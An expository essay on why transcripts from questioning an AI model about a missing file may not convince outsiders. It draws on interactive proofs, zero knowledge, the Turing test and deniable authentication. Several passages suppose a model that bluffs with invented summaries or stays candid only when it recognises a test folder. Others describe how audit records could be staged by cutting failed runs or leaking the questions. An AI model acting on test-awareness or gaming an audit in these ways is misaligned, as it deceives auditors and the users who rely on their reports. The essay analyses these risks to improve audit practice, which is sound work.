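# Why interactive evidence about an AI model may not transfer to third parties

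## How questioning a model convinces the auditor

In an AI audit, an auditor examines an AI model to report on how it behaves. Much of the audit consists of questioning, in which the auditor (a person, a team or another program) gives the model a task, reads the response and uses it to choose the next task. The provider is the company or body that runs the model. Outsiders are regulators, customers, journalists and anyone else who took no part in the questioning, and they see only what the auditor or the provider publishes.

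An auditor can question a model, become rightly convinced that it is reliable, and publish a transcript that gives outsiders far less reason to agree. Evidence is transferable when its record should persuade an outsider about as much as the questioning persuaded the auditor. Much audit evidence is not transferable because of how the questioning convinced the auditor.

### Asking about a missing file

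A language model is a program that takes in a text, called the prompt, and writes a reply piece by piece. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce a frank answer on one run and a misleading one on the next, so a single answer is poor evidence of what the model usually does. A transcript is the written record of one exchange with a model. A log records every exchange in the audit, the settings, and the runs that the auditor threw away.

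Suppose a user asks a model to summarise the sales figures in a spreadsheet that is not in the folder. The model may report that the file is missing, or it may write a plausible summary based on the file's name and a general idea of what sales figures look like. The user may not notice until somebody acts on the numbers. An auditor wants to know whether a particular model tells the user that the file is missing. This is a practical concern for providers too. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for two of the company's models, has a section headed "Blocker Deception", where a blocker is an obstacle that stops a task from going ahead.

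The auditor sets up the missing-file task twenty times, and the model admits the problem every time. How far should that move the auditor? The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Say that a reliable model admits the problem 95% of the time and an unreliable one 50% of the time. A single admission is then 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9 times more probable from the reliable model, which is not much. But the ratios of separate tries multiply:

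(0.95 / 0.50)^20 = 1.9^20 ≈ 376,000

The result multiplies the auditor's prior odds. An auditor who started with odds of 100 to 1 that the model was unreliable would end with odds of about 3,760 to 1 that it was reliable. A failure shifts the odds more than a success does, because a silence about the missing file has a ratio of 0.05 / 0.50 and so divides the odds by ten. With one silence in twenty tries, the evidence still favours "reliable" by nearly 20,000 to 1. With four silences, that falls to less than 3 to 1, and with five the evidence favours "unreliable".

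The figure of 376,000 is valid only if the tries are independent. Each has to start in a fresh conversation, and the tasks have to differ, because twenty near-copies of one task tell the auditor little about any other. The figure also depends on which unreliable model the auditor has in mind. Twenty clean answers nearly rule out a model that bluffs half the time. But against a model that admits the problem 90% of the time, the same answers give a ratio of (0.95 / 0.90)^20, or about 2.9, which is weak evidence.

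### Interactive proofs

Theoretical computer science has a precise account of how questions and answers can establish a claim. An ordinary mathematical proof is a text that anybody can check at any time, whereas an interactive proof, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, is a conversation between a prover and a verifier. The prover, who may have unlimited computing power, tries to convince the verifier, who has only modest computing power but can toss coins and base questions on the results. At the end, the verifier accepts or rejects the claim.

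*Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) sets out two conditions that such a conversation must meet. Completeness requires that if the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier with very high probability. Soundness requires that if the claim is false, the verifier rejects it with very high probability, whatever the prover does. In both cases, the chance of error must shrink faster than the inverse of any fixed power of the problem's length. Soundness therefore protects the verifier even against cheating strategies it could not have thought of.

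The verifier's coin tosses are essential. Without them, as Goldreich and colleagues note, interactive proofs can establish only claims that already have short written proofs. A prover who can predict every question can write out the whole conversation beforehand and hand it over as the proof.

Their best-known example concerns graphs. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A square and a triangle with a tail both have four points and four lines, but they are not isomorphic, because only the second contains a loop of three points. A prover who wants to show that two large graphs are isomorphic can write down the relabelling. Showing that they are *not* isomorphic is harder, because it means ruling out every possible relabelling, and even twenty points allow about 2.4 × 10^18 of them.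 When Goldreich and colleagues wrote, nobody knew a general way to write a short proof of such a claim.

A conversation can do it. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) uses a round-by-round version. With the graphs labelled G0 and G1, each round goes as follows.

1. The verifier tosses a coin in private and picks G0 or G1 by the result.
2. The verifier shuffles the labels of the chosen graph at random and sends the shuffled copy to the prover.
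3. The prover replies with 0 or 1, naming the graph from which the copy came.
4. The verifier compares the reply with the coin. If they differ, the verifier rejects the claim. If they agree, the verifier may go on to another round.

If the two graphs are different, the shuffled copy matches only one of them, and a prover with enough computing power names it correctly every time. If the graphs are the same, a shuffled copy of G0 looks exactly like a shuffled copy of G1, so no amount of computing power can recover the coin flip from the message. The prover can only guess, and guesses right half the time. The chance of guessing right in every round is 1 in 4 for two rounds and 1 in 1,048,576 for twenty. Goldreich and colleagues have the verifier send a batch of shuffled copies at once, as many as the graph has lines. This has the same effect, since m copies leave a chance of at most 1 in 2^m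 of fooling the verifier.

The arithmetic is similar to that of the missing-file audit: each correct reply about the graphs doubles the odds, and each admission about the file multiplies them by 1.9. But the half in the graph protocol is proven for every possible prover, while the 50% in the audit was an assumption about one kind of bad model. Strictly speaking, the audit therefore has a likelihood ratio but no soundness, since a provider could have built another kind of bad model, such as one that is candid whenever the folder looks like a test folder.

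### From a sample of answers to a general capacity

The graph protocol also differs from an audit in that it settles one fixed fact, while an auditor wants to know how a model would behave on a vast number of tasks that nobody will ever give it. Philosophers argued about this long before language models, when discussing the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

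*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) raises the difficulty by challenging the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Block grants for the sake of argument that one can say what a "sensible" reply is. He then notes that English has finitely many words, so there are finitely many conversations that a person could type in an hour. He imagines a large team of programmers listing all those in which one party's contributions are sensible, modelling the replies on what his Aunt Bertha might say. Each time a judge types a sentence, a machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line. The machine fully has the capacity to reply sensibly, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and he credits any wit it displays to the programmers. He concludes that behaviour alone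 cannot establish whether a system is intelligent, because how it produces its answers also matters.

Shieber accepts that the machine is conceivable but argues that questioning can rule it out, with a margin of error too small to matter. He says explicitly that he is drawing an analogy between the Turing test and interactive proof, not claiming that the test is an interactive proof in the mathematical sense.

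His argument starts with capacity. Imagine a black dartboard with a red region of unknown size. Somebody throws a hundred darts entirely at random and 75 land in the red. It would be very surprising if the red region covered less than half of the board. Now let the board be the set of all possible questions and the red region the questions to which a system replies well. Shieber counts a system as having a general capacity if it replies well to at least 50% of all possible questions, and he sets the pass mark on the sample at 75%. The error to fear is a system that falls below 50% on the whole and scores above 75% on the k questions that happen to come up. A standard result on random samples, the Chernoff bound, puts a ceiling on the probability of that error:

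exp(−k/16)

The ceiling comes from counting failures. A system at the 50% line should fail about k/2 questions, and to pass it must fail at most k/4. The probability of falling short of an expected number μ by at least a fraction δ is at most exp(−μδ²/2). Here μ = k/2 and δ = 1/2, so the ceiling is exp(−k/16).

Shieber's thresholds are low for an audit. Hardly anyone would call a model reliable because it reports missing files more than half the time. The same formula works for stricter thresholds. The table compares his case with one where the claim is "above 90%" and the pass mark is 95%, which gives a ceiling of exp(−k/80).

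| Questions (k) | Claim above 50%, pass mark 75% | Claim above 90%, pass mark 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 518 | 1 in 3.5 |
| 300 | 1 in 139 million | 1 in 43 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1.4 × 10^27 | 1 in 268,000 |

(Shieber prints 1 in 10^10 for 300 questions, which does not follow from his formula.) These figures are upper bounds, and the true chances are lower. For example, a system that is right exactly half the time scores 75 or more out of 100 about once in 3.5 million samples. Still, the right-hand column gives a fair idea of how many questions a strong claim requires. It takes 500 questions there to reach the assurance that 100 provide in the left-hand column.

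The argument so far does not exclude the Aunt Bertha machine, which replies well to everything from memory, so Shieber considers how much storage it would need. The space needed to memorise answers to a given set of questions grows in proportion to the length of the set, but the space needed for a fixed share of *all possible* questions grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. A good score on a random sample is evidence about all possible questions, so a machine that earned it by memory alone would need the exponential amount. Shieber puts the storage capacity of the observable universe at no more than 10^184 bits and rounds it up to 10^200 to be generous. At about one bit of information per character of English, there are more than 10^200 possible conversations of some 670 characters, or 140 words, so less than a minute of talk is enough to exclude the machine. If the estimate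 of the universe's capacity were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, the talk would have to last about four minutes.

Block anticipated this kind of objection, and gives a figure of 10^1500 possible strings for an hour's test. He answers that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. He adds that anyone who defends the test by forbidding exponential storage has conceded his point, because that is a condition on how the machine works inside. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, rejects that point and holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour matters rather than its inner process.

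The dispute matters less to an auditor than to a philosopher, because Block's machine would have to be larger than the universe, and Shieber has the better argument about any machine that could be built. But a small version of Block's machine is still possible, one that has memorised the answers to a known list of questions. The answers to twenty missing-file tasks would take up very little storage.

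Random sampling is the weaker part of Shieber's argument when it is applied to audits. His bound requires questions drawn uniformly and independently from the whole space of possible questions, but no auditor can draw uniformly from all the tasks in which a file might be missing. In practice the auditor writes a set of tasks, or has a program write it, and draws from it, so the guarantee covers only those tasks. If they all involve a spreadsheet in an office folder, a thousand clean answers guarantee nothing about how the model will respond when a configuration file is missing in the middle of a software project.

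### What adaptive probing adds

Auditors rarely ask only randomly drawn questions. They use adaptive probing, choosing each question based on the answers so far, as examiners have always done. *A Formalization of the Turing Test* (Bradford and Wollowski, 1994), which modelled the test as an interactive proof before Shieber did, observes that an examiner has time for only a small fraction of the reasonable questions, and can challenge weak or unusual answers to bring out inconsistencies.

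An auditor who chooses each question in light of earlier answers can locate a model's failures with far fewer questions than a fixed list, which spreads its questions evenly, even over cases the model handles well. Suppose a model reports missing files in short jobs but stops reporting them once a job runs past a certain number of steps, somewhere between 1 and 1,000. The auditor tries a job of 500 steps, and the model reports the missing file. At 750 steps it doesn't, so the auditor tries 625 and keeps halving the interval. Ten questions find the exact number of steps, because 2^10 is 1,024. Ten evenly spaced questions fixed in advance would leave a gap of about 90 steps, and a fixed list would need a question for nearly every length to do as well. Random sampling can make the model's answers vary, so a real auditor would repeat each question a few times before halving again, but the advantage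 remains large. Shieber makes the general point in a footnote that a judge who designs new tests in light of earlier ones can, in theory, cut the error dramatically.

Adaptive questions are also hard to prepare for. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist, worked by spotting key words. It ranked "father" above "everybody", so a remark about a father who feared everybody brought a stock question about fathers. People confided in it, but Block notes that it rarely fooled people for long if they had set out to explore what it could do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* similarly observes that Turing's proposal requires a machine to survive repeated interrogation by someone who knows that one of the two parties is a machine, which is much harder than impressing a casual user. In the missing-file audit, a model that has learned to say "I could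 not find the file" in stock situations may pass any list of them. But that phrase doesn't prepare it for an auditor who then asks which folders it looked in, or who puts an older version of the file next to where the missing one should be to see whether the model quietly uses it.

Questions that the auditor chose because of earlier answers are not an independent random sample, so exp(−k/16) no longer applies to them, and the share of failures among them does not estimate how often a user would meet a failure. An auditor who finds a weak spot and asks thirty questions inside it may see the model stay silent all thirty times, even if it is silent in only one job out of a thousand. A careful audit therefore uses randomly drawn questions to estimate how often the model fails and adaptive questions to find out where, and keeps the two sets of results separate.

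### What the conviction rests on

All of these calculations assume that someone judged the answers correctly. That is trivial in the graph protocol, where the verifier compares two bits, but whether a model has admitted that a file is missing can be a matter of opinion. A hurried reader or a grading program might accept "This summary reflects the information available" as an admission. Suppose the grader passes half of the answers that don't admit the file is missing. The reliable model then appears to pass 97.5% of the time and the unreliable one 75%, so each clean answer multiplies the ratio by 1.3 instead of 1.9. Twenty clean answers give a ratio of about 190, which is smaller by a factor of two thousand, although the recorded score is still twenty out of twenty.

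The auditor's twenty answers are evidence about the system that gave them, under the conditions in which it gave them, so the claim must be about that same system. Block describes a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. Shieber points out that a six-line program could pass two simultaneous Turing tests in the same way, by relaying each judge's remarks to the other. An auditor who reaches a model over the internet sees only replies, and has to trust that they come from the model named in the contract rather than a stronger one. Less dramatic mismatches are more likely. The provider may update the model a week later, or give customers a version with different standing instructions or without access to the folder listing, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

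The questions must also be unpredictable. In the graph protocol, a prover who learns the result of the private coin flip can answer every round correctly even if the two graphs are identical. The missing-file audit has the same weakness. If the provider knew the twenty tasks in advance and drilled an unreliable model on them, that model would almost certainly pass all twenty, while a reliable model that passes each task 95% of the time would pass all twenty only about 36% of the time. The likelihood ratio drops from 376,000 to 0.36, so a perfect score becomes, if anything, slight evidence *against* reliability. The auditor can often rule this out, having thought up the questions just before asking them and shown them to nobody. An outsider who reads the same questions and answers lacks this first-hand knowledge, which is one of Shieber's reasons for holding that such a test convinces only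 the person asking the questions.

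## Simulability: transcripts that could have been faked

Computer scientists often use a story about a cave to explain the outsider's difficulty. Quisquater, Guillou and Berson told it at a cryptography conference in 1989, in *How to Explain Zero-Knowledge Protocols to Your Children*.

### The cave and the two tapes

A cave forks just inside its entrance into a left and a right passage. The passages are separated at the far end by a wall that slides open for anyone who says the magic words. A researcher, Mick Ali, wants to show a television reporter that he knows the words without revealing them. He goes in alone and walks down one of the passages. The reporter then follows with a camera as far as the fork, tosses a coin, and calls out "left" or "right" depending on the result. Mick Ali comes out on that side. They film this forty times and he never fails. Someone who didn't know the words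 would succeed only if they had already picked the side the reporter called. The chance of doing that forty times in a row is 1 in 2^40, or about one in a trillion, so the reporter has strong reason to believe him.

A rival network wants the story too, but Mick Ali has sold exclusive rights and refuses to take part. The rival reporter hires an actor who looks like him. The actor comes out of the wrong passage about half the time, so the reporter cuts those scenes and keeps filming until there are forty good ones, which takes about 80 attempts. Both networks broadcast their films on the same evening. The matter goes to court, where neither the judges nor their experts can tell which film is genuine. "The tapes alone were not enough to judge by," Quisquater and colleagues write. The first reporter, who stood in the cave and tossed the coin, is convinced but cannot pass that conviction on to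 the court or the viewers.

The forgery takes little effort because the rival can cut individual failed scenes. If every failure meant starting the whole series again, the rival would need about 2^40 tries. One way to force this is to build forty caves, one on each floor of a tall building, and film them all at once, so that a single wrong exit spoils the take. Another is to use one cave with a trillion passages and ask a single question.

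Neither precaution stops the other forgery that Quisquater and colleagues describe. The rival and the actor can agree beforehand on a random-looking list of forty lefts and rights. During filming, the reporter pretends to choose on the spot, and the actor always walks into the correct passage. This leaves no failures to cut, and it works equally well with a million million passages. Schneier (1996) retells the story in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, with a camcorder and both kinds of forgery, and concludes that the person holding the recording cannot use it to convince anybody else.

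Both methods work on the missing-file audit. The unreliable model from the earlier example admits half the time that the file is missing, so a forger who reruns each task until the model makes the admission needs about 40 runs to collect twenty clean transcripts. With a model that makes the admission only one time in ten, the forger needs about 200. Cutting is easier with software than with film, because the forger can save a conversation just before the crucial reply and generate that reply again. If outsiders could be sure that the twenty tasks ran in one unbroken series, a forger using the model that bluffs half the time would need about a million tries at the series, which may be enough to deter the forgery. With a model that bluffs one time in ten, the forger would need only about eight tries. A ban on cuts therefore protects well against very bad models but does little to stop forgeries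 with fairly bad ones.

In an audit, prior agreement takes the form of the question leak described earlier, except that here the auditor is complicit. Even a complete log of the audit shows nothing wrong, because the agreement was made beforehand. A forger can also type the transcript without using the model, unless something ties the text to the machine that supposedly wrote it.

### Zero knowledge and the simulator

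The rival's tape illustrates an idea central to modern cryptography. Vadhan (2007) points out in *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge* that anyone who receives an ordinary written proof can convince others by copying it, which the prover sometimes does not want. Blum (1986), in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, describes a zero-knowledge proof, a conversation that gives highly convincing evidence that a theorem is true and that the prover knows a proof, but provides no further information about the proof.

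*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) defines "no further information" in terms of what the verifier could have produced alone. The verifier's view is everything it sees, which consists of the messages and its own coin tosses. A simulator is an efficient program that receives the claim and outputs an imitation of the view without contacting the prover. The proof is zero-knowledge if, for every efficient verifier, including one that breaks the rules to extract more, there is a simulator whose imitations are indistinguishable from genuine views for every true claim.

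Genuine and simulated samples are "indistinguishable" if a judge who is given one of them, and must answer 0 or 1, answers 1 almost equally often in both cases. The answer is then no help in telling where the sample came from. Goldwasser and colleagues set the same limit on the difference between the two frequencies as on the chance of error in an interactive proof. The strictest version of the definition requires the genuine and simulated views to have exactly the same probabilities. The most general version, which is the one people usually mean, requires only that judges with limited computing time can't tell them apart. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) still uses a definition of this kind.

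The graph protocol of the last section has a simple simulator as long as the verifier follows the rules. The simulator tosses a coin, shuffles the graph the coin picks, and writes down the toss as the prover's reply. A verifier who breaks the rules may learn more. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a similar protocol about numbers, in which the verifier is supposed to send numbers it has constructed at random. If it sends 42 instead, it learns from the reply a fact about 42 that it may have had no way of working out.

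Lindell's *How To Simulate It* (2017) explains a simulator that works like the rival reporter. The prover claims that the points of a certain graph can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. In each round, the prover shuffles the three colours at random and puts each point's colour in a locked box. The verifier names a line, and the prover opens the boxes at its two ends. The verifier sees two different colours, which is all it would see for any valid colouring. If no valid colouring exists, at least one line has the same colour at both ends, and the verifier has some chance of naming it. For a graph with 30 points and 100 lines, Lindell's version has 3,000 rounds, and a cheating prover has less than a 1 in 10^13 chance of passing them all.

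The simulator has no colouring. It guesses which line the verifier will name, puts two different colours in the boxes at the ends of that line, and fills the other boxes with junk. If the verifier names a different line, the simulator resets the verifier to its state at the start of the round and guesses again. With 100 lines, this takes about 100 guesses a round, or 300,000 in all. Lindell compares resetting the verifier to restoring a saved snapshot of a virtual machine, which then runs with no trace of the failed attempt.

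A simulator can "prove" a claim without knowing why it is true. This does not contradict soundness because, as Lindell explains, the simulator can rewind the verifier and a real prover cannot. An auditor questioning a model is in the same position as the real verifier, since nobody can take back an answer the auditor has already read. But whoever prepares the record afterwards can discard as many answers as they like.

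### Faked proofs of false claims

The definition only requires the simulator to imitate conversations about *true* claims, but an outsider worries about false ones. If simulated transcripts of false claims looked wrong, outsiders could learn to spot them, and a transcript that looked right would be good evidence for its claim.

A problem is hard if no efficient program can separate its true claims from its false ones. For such a problem, the simulator must produce genuine-looking transcripts for at least some false claims, and for typical ones if the problem is hard in typical cases. If an efficient program could recognise the simulator's transcripts of false claims as faulty, anyone could efficiently find out whether a claim was true by running the simulator on it and checking the transcript. *Lower Bounds for Zero-knowledge on the Internet* uses related reasoning to turn an assumed simulator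 into an efficient prover that succeeds on true claims and fails on false ones.

In the graph protocol, a simulator given two copies of the same graph still tosses its coin, shuffles, and writes down the correct reply every time. With small graphs this deceives nobody, because an outsider can compare the graphs without a transcript. Krenn, Samelin and Slamanig (2025) build a secure digital signature scheme around a fake of this sort, a simulated proof that 1 = 2.

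Some researchers define non-transferability in terms of a simulator. *Unconditional Proofs-of-Work and Other Possibilities of Thermodynamic Cryptography* (2022) studies proofs that somebody has spent energy on a task. In the simplest scheme, the prover gives the recipient the product of the work, and the recipient can then show it to a judge and take the credit. The paper calls a scheme non-transferable if a simulator with no more energy than the recipient could reproduce everything in the recipient's memory at the end.

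### Why model answers need a weaker property

An AI model's answers are not zero-knowledge. An auditor learns from the missing-file tasks how the model words its replies, which folders it can read and what it tries before giving up, among other things. The auditor could have worked out very little of this without the model. The theorems about zero-knowledge proofs therefore do not apply to audits.

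But the case against published transcripts requires only that they be simulable, a much weaker condition than zero knowledge. A transcript is simulable if someone could have produced one that looks the same without the fact it seems to show being true. The following example, adapted from Goldwasser and colleagues with small numbers, shows that a conversation can teach the questioner a great deal and still leave a simulable transcript.

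1. Both parties know the number 77, and the verifier would like to know its factors.
2. The verifier secretly picks 10, squares it, divides by 77 and sends the prover the remainder, 23.
3. The prover replies with a number, chosen at random, whose square also leaves 23. There are four of these: 10, 32, 45 and 67. Say that the reply is 32.
4. The verifier subtracts its secret 10 from 32 and gets 22, which shares the factor 11 with 77. So 77 is 7 × 11.

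The replies 10 and 67 would have taught the verifier nothing, so the trick works half the time. With a number hundreds of digits long, the factors would be a valuable secret. Yet the text of the exchange consists only of 23 and 32, and anybody can produce such a pair by writing down 32 and squaring it. The verifier learned the factors by combining the reply with the 10 that it had kept to itself. (If it now publishes 7 and 11, outsiders can check them by multiplication and do not need the transcript.)

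An auditor's conviction similarly depends on knowing that the questions were new and that nobody discarded any answers, which the transcript does not show.

### The argument and its premises

The argument that a transcript should not persuade outsiders runs as follows.

- An outsider sees only the record.
- The record is about as likely to look this way if the claim is false as if it is true.
- Evidence that is equally likely either way has a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the odds where they were.
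- Therefore the record should hardly move the outsider.

The likelihood-ratio step is arithmetic, so any weakness must be in what the outsider sees or how likely the record is.

Outsiders usually have more than the record. They know who published it and what that person would lose by being caught in a lie, and they may be able to question the model themselves. The court in the story could have sent its own expert to the cave. But the premise also understates the problem, because even watching the audit live would not be enough. Shieber notes that the force of interactive proofs in general depends on the verifier having chosen certain bits at random and kept them secret, and only the verifier knows whether that happened. Someone watching over the auditor's shoulder sees each question appear on the screen, but would not see an email in which the auditor had sent the same questions to the provider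 the night before. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that a verifier need not trust the prover, only the randomness of its own coin tosses; an outsider has to trust that the verifier's coin tosses were random.

Shieber describes a "cooked demo", in which the person asking the questions keeps to a line of conversation that the system's builders have prepared. The performance impresses the audience but not the participants, who know what went into it. He adds that many researchers on language systems have learned to distrust published transcripts for this reason, and that the only way to be sure a demonstration is not cooked is to ask the questions oneself. A judge in a Turing test could also write a sensible conversation alone, with no machine involved. Non-transferability is a nuisance in audits, but Shieber notes that cryptographers usually want it in their proofs and that Turing tests have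 it by accident.

The claim that the record is about as likely either way is more open to dispute. It does not hold for every record. Schneier admits that in the cave the prover could go in on one side and come out on the other in full view, and an unbroken film of that would be much harder to fake. Even when a record is simulable, the claim does not follow, because simulability means that a forger could have made the record, not that people often forge such records. If the judges knew for certain that exactly one of the two tapes was genuine, they could conclude that Mick Ali had the secret without finding out which tape it was. The only obstacle is that both tapes might be fake. Cryptographers rightly design for the worst case, in which any record that could have been forged may have been, but an outsider deciding whether to rely on an audit needs to know how probable forgery is.

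### What a small doubt does to the odds

Let s be the probability that somebody staged the record, in the sense that it would show nothing but clean answers whatever the model is like. The doubt covers a dishonest auditor, a leak of the questions and a provider who discards bad runs. Let p be the chance that a reliable model admits the file is missing and q the chance that an unreliable one does. A spotless record of n answers can come about in two ways: somebody staged it, or the audit was genuine and the model happened to pass every time. So

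P(spotless record, if reliable) = s + (1 − s) × p^n

P(spotless record, if unreliable) = s + (1 − s) × q^n

The outsider's likelihood ratio is the first quantity divided by the second. With s = 0 it is (p/q)^n, which is the auditor's own ratio. Now take the figures from the earlier example, p = 0.95, q = 0.50 and n = 20, and let the outsider give a probability of 5% to staging:

(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.358) / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00000095) ≈ 0.391 / 0.050 ≈ 7.8

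The auditor's likelihood ratio of 376,000 to 1 shrinks to 7.8 to 1 for the outsider. Both reasoned correctly from the same starting odds of 100 to 1 against the model being reliable, but the auditor ended at 3,760 to 1 in favour and the outsider at about 13 to 1 against.

More clean answers do not help the outsider, as the table shows.

| Clean answers in a row | Auditor's ratio | Chance that a reliable model gives them all | Outsider's ratio, with 5% doubt |
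|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 95% | 1.8 |
| 8 | 170 | 66% | 12.7 |
| 20 | 376,000 | 36% | 7.8 |
| 40 | 1.4 × 10^11 | 13% | 3.4 |
| 100 | 7.5 × 10^27 | 0.6% | 1.1 |

The outsider's ratio peaks at eight answers and then falls towards 1. At first, each clean answer mainly counts against the unreliable model. After about eight, the record is so unlikely to have come from an honest audit of an unreliable model that further clean answers add little. But a reliable model also errs one time in twenty, so a longer unbroken run is less likely to come from a genuine audit, while a staged record has no errors at any length. Longer runs are therefore stronger evidence of staging. An outsider who began with even odds on the model would raise the probability of staging from 5% to about 23% after twenty perfect answers and 45% after forty.

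*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses this effect in cases where nobody need be dishonest. In one example, the police ask a series of witnesses to pick a suspect out of a line-up. Using error rates from published experiments, Gunn and colleagues assume that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. In a biased line-up, where the suspect stands out, witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. If one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the evidence is strongest with five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three. If one in 100 is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise a 50% prior probability of guilt to 95%. Gunn and colleagues connect this with an ancient Jewish law under which a defendant went free if all the judges of the Sanhedrin voted to convict.

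The fall in the outsider's ratio after eight answers depends on forgers making only spotless records. If they did, a record with nineteen admissions and one silence would have to come from a real audit, and the outsider could accept the full ratio of nearly 20,000 to 1. Forgers who realise this will include a silence or two. If their records contain slips exactly as often as a reliable model's do, length no longer counts against a record, but the outsider's ratio can never exceed 1/s, however many answers there are. Here s is the outsider's doubt about staging, so a doubt of 5% limits the ratio to 20. This ceiling is a more robust result than the decline because it still holds when the forger is careful.

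The formula also assumes that staging is equally likely whether the model is good or bad. This is generous, because a provider with a bad model has more reason to cheat. If the chance of staging is 1% for a reliable model and 10% for an unreliable one, twenty perfect answers give a ratio of 3.6. A hundred perfect answers give about 0.16, which is evidence against the model by roughly 6 to 1.

The value of s is therefore crucial, and readers may reasonably choose different values. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes proposals to reduce the doubt by running safety tests inside secure hardware, so that outsiders need not trust the audit organisation's staff or equipment. Science has mostly relied on experience instead. An anonymous reviewer of Shieber's paper urged him not to make too much of non-transferability, since a scientist can also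 publish a wrong or cooked result and readers did not run the experiment either. Shieber agrees. He replies that readers trust the system of scholarly publishing largely on statistical grounds, since wrong results fail to replicate, cooked ones occasionally come to light, and both turn out to be rare. He thinks this shows how far science itself depends on an interactive notion of proof.

The reply is sound, and it means that science has an estimate of s. Outsiders cannot assume that estimate applies to AI audits, where the provider controls the model and has money at stake in the result. They would need a comparable count of audits that were found to be wrong when other people repeated them. Without that count, the 5% is a guess.

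## Deniable authentication: records whose origin cannot be proved

Readers of a published transcript of the missing-file audit may doubt whether the named model wrote the replies and, if it did, whether they show that the model reports missing files. These doubts are separate, because an auditor may have picked a genuine but unrepresentative transcript out of forty attempts, or typed a typical one by hand. Cryptographers have studied the question of origin on its own since the 1990s, mostly for people who do not want their messages traced to them. They call a record deniable if it convinced its recipient of who produced it but cannot prove this to others.

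### Tags and signatures

Suppose the provider and the auditor share a secret key, a long random number that nobody else knows. *New Approaches for Deniable Authentication* (Di Raimondo and Gennaro, 2009) describes how two such parties authenticate a message.

1. The provider puts the key and the message, say "The file is missing", through a public formula. The result is a short string known as a tag.
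2. The provider sends the message and the tag.
3. The auditor puts the same key and the received message through the same formula, and checks that the result matches the tag.

Anyone without the key would have to guess the tag, and a guess at a 128-bit tag succeeds about once in 3 × 10^38 tries. So someone who held the key made the tag. Only the auditor and the provider hold the key, and the auditor knows it did not make the tag itself, so the provider must have made it.

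An outsider cannot conclude from the tag that the provider sent the message, because the auditor also held the key and could have tagged any message with it. The tag is equally likely whether the provider sent the message or the auditor invented it. Giving the outsider the key does not help, because the auditor could have made up a key and computed tags to match.

A digital signature removes the symmetry by using two keys. The provider signs with a secret key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Because the auditor cannot make signatures, an outsider with the right public key can tell who signed as well as the auditor can. The proof lasts as long as somebody keeps a copy of the signed record, and the signer can deny signing it only by arguing that the secret key was stolen.

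### Off-the-Record messaging

Lasting proof of who wrote a message is useful for a contract but unwelcome in a private chat. *Off-the-Record Communication, or, Why Not To Use PGP* (Borisov, Goldberg and Brewer, 2004) describes a scenario in which an eavesdropper stores Alice's encrypted and signed emails to Bob for years and then gets hold of Bob's secret key. The eavesdropper can now read every message, and Alice's signatures prove that she wrote them. The paper proposes Off-the-Record messaging, which assures Bob that he is hearing from Alice but is designed so that nobody, including Bob, can prove what she wrote.

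Alice and Bob first create a shared key using Diffie–Hellman key agreement. In an example with small numbers, both know 23 and 5. Alice secretly picks 6, divides 5^6 by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 8. Bob secretly picks 15, does the same with 5^15 and sends Alice the remainder, 19. Alice then divides 19^6 by 23, Bob divides 8^15 by 23, and both get the remainder 2, which is their shared secret. An eavesdropper sees only the 8 and the 19. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to calculate the secret from those.

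Alice signs the 8 she sends in the first exchange, so Bob knows it is hers, but she never signs a message. The messages carry tags made with keys that she and Bob both derive from the shared secret.

Borisov and colleagues then deliberately make forgery easier. They choose a form of encryption in which changing one character of the scrambled text changes the character at the same position in the message. Someone who guesses that a message reads "The file is missing" can alter it to read "The file is present", which has the same length, without knowing the encryption key. At first the tag would reveal the change. But once Bob has received and checked the messages, Alice publishes the old tag keys, and anyone can then write a message with a valid tag.

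### Proofs meant for one person

Di Raimondo and Gennaro point out that the signed numbers in a key exchange of this kind may still let Bob prove that he spoke to Alice, though not what she told him. Dwork, Naor and Sahai set out to remove even that evidence in *Concurrent zero-knowledge*, first presented in 1998. They formalized deniable authentication for the case where only the sender has a public key.

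1. Bob picks a random key, encrypts it so that only Alice can decrypt it, and sends it to her.
2. Alice decrypts the key and uses it to tag her message.
3. Bob checks the tag.

Bob is convinced because nobody but Alice could have recovered the key. But he chose the key himself, so he could have written both halves of the exchange without her, much as a simulator does. This argument fails if somebody else made the encrypted key and Bob only forwarded it, because then he could not have computed Alice's tag. Dwork and colleagues add another challenge and response so that they can prove deniability, but their proof relies on rewinding Bob, and nobody can rewind a person following the exchange from outside.

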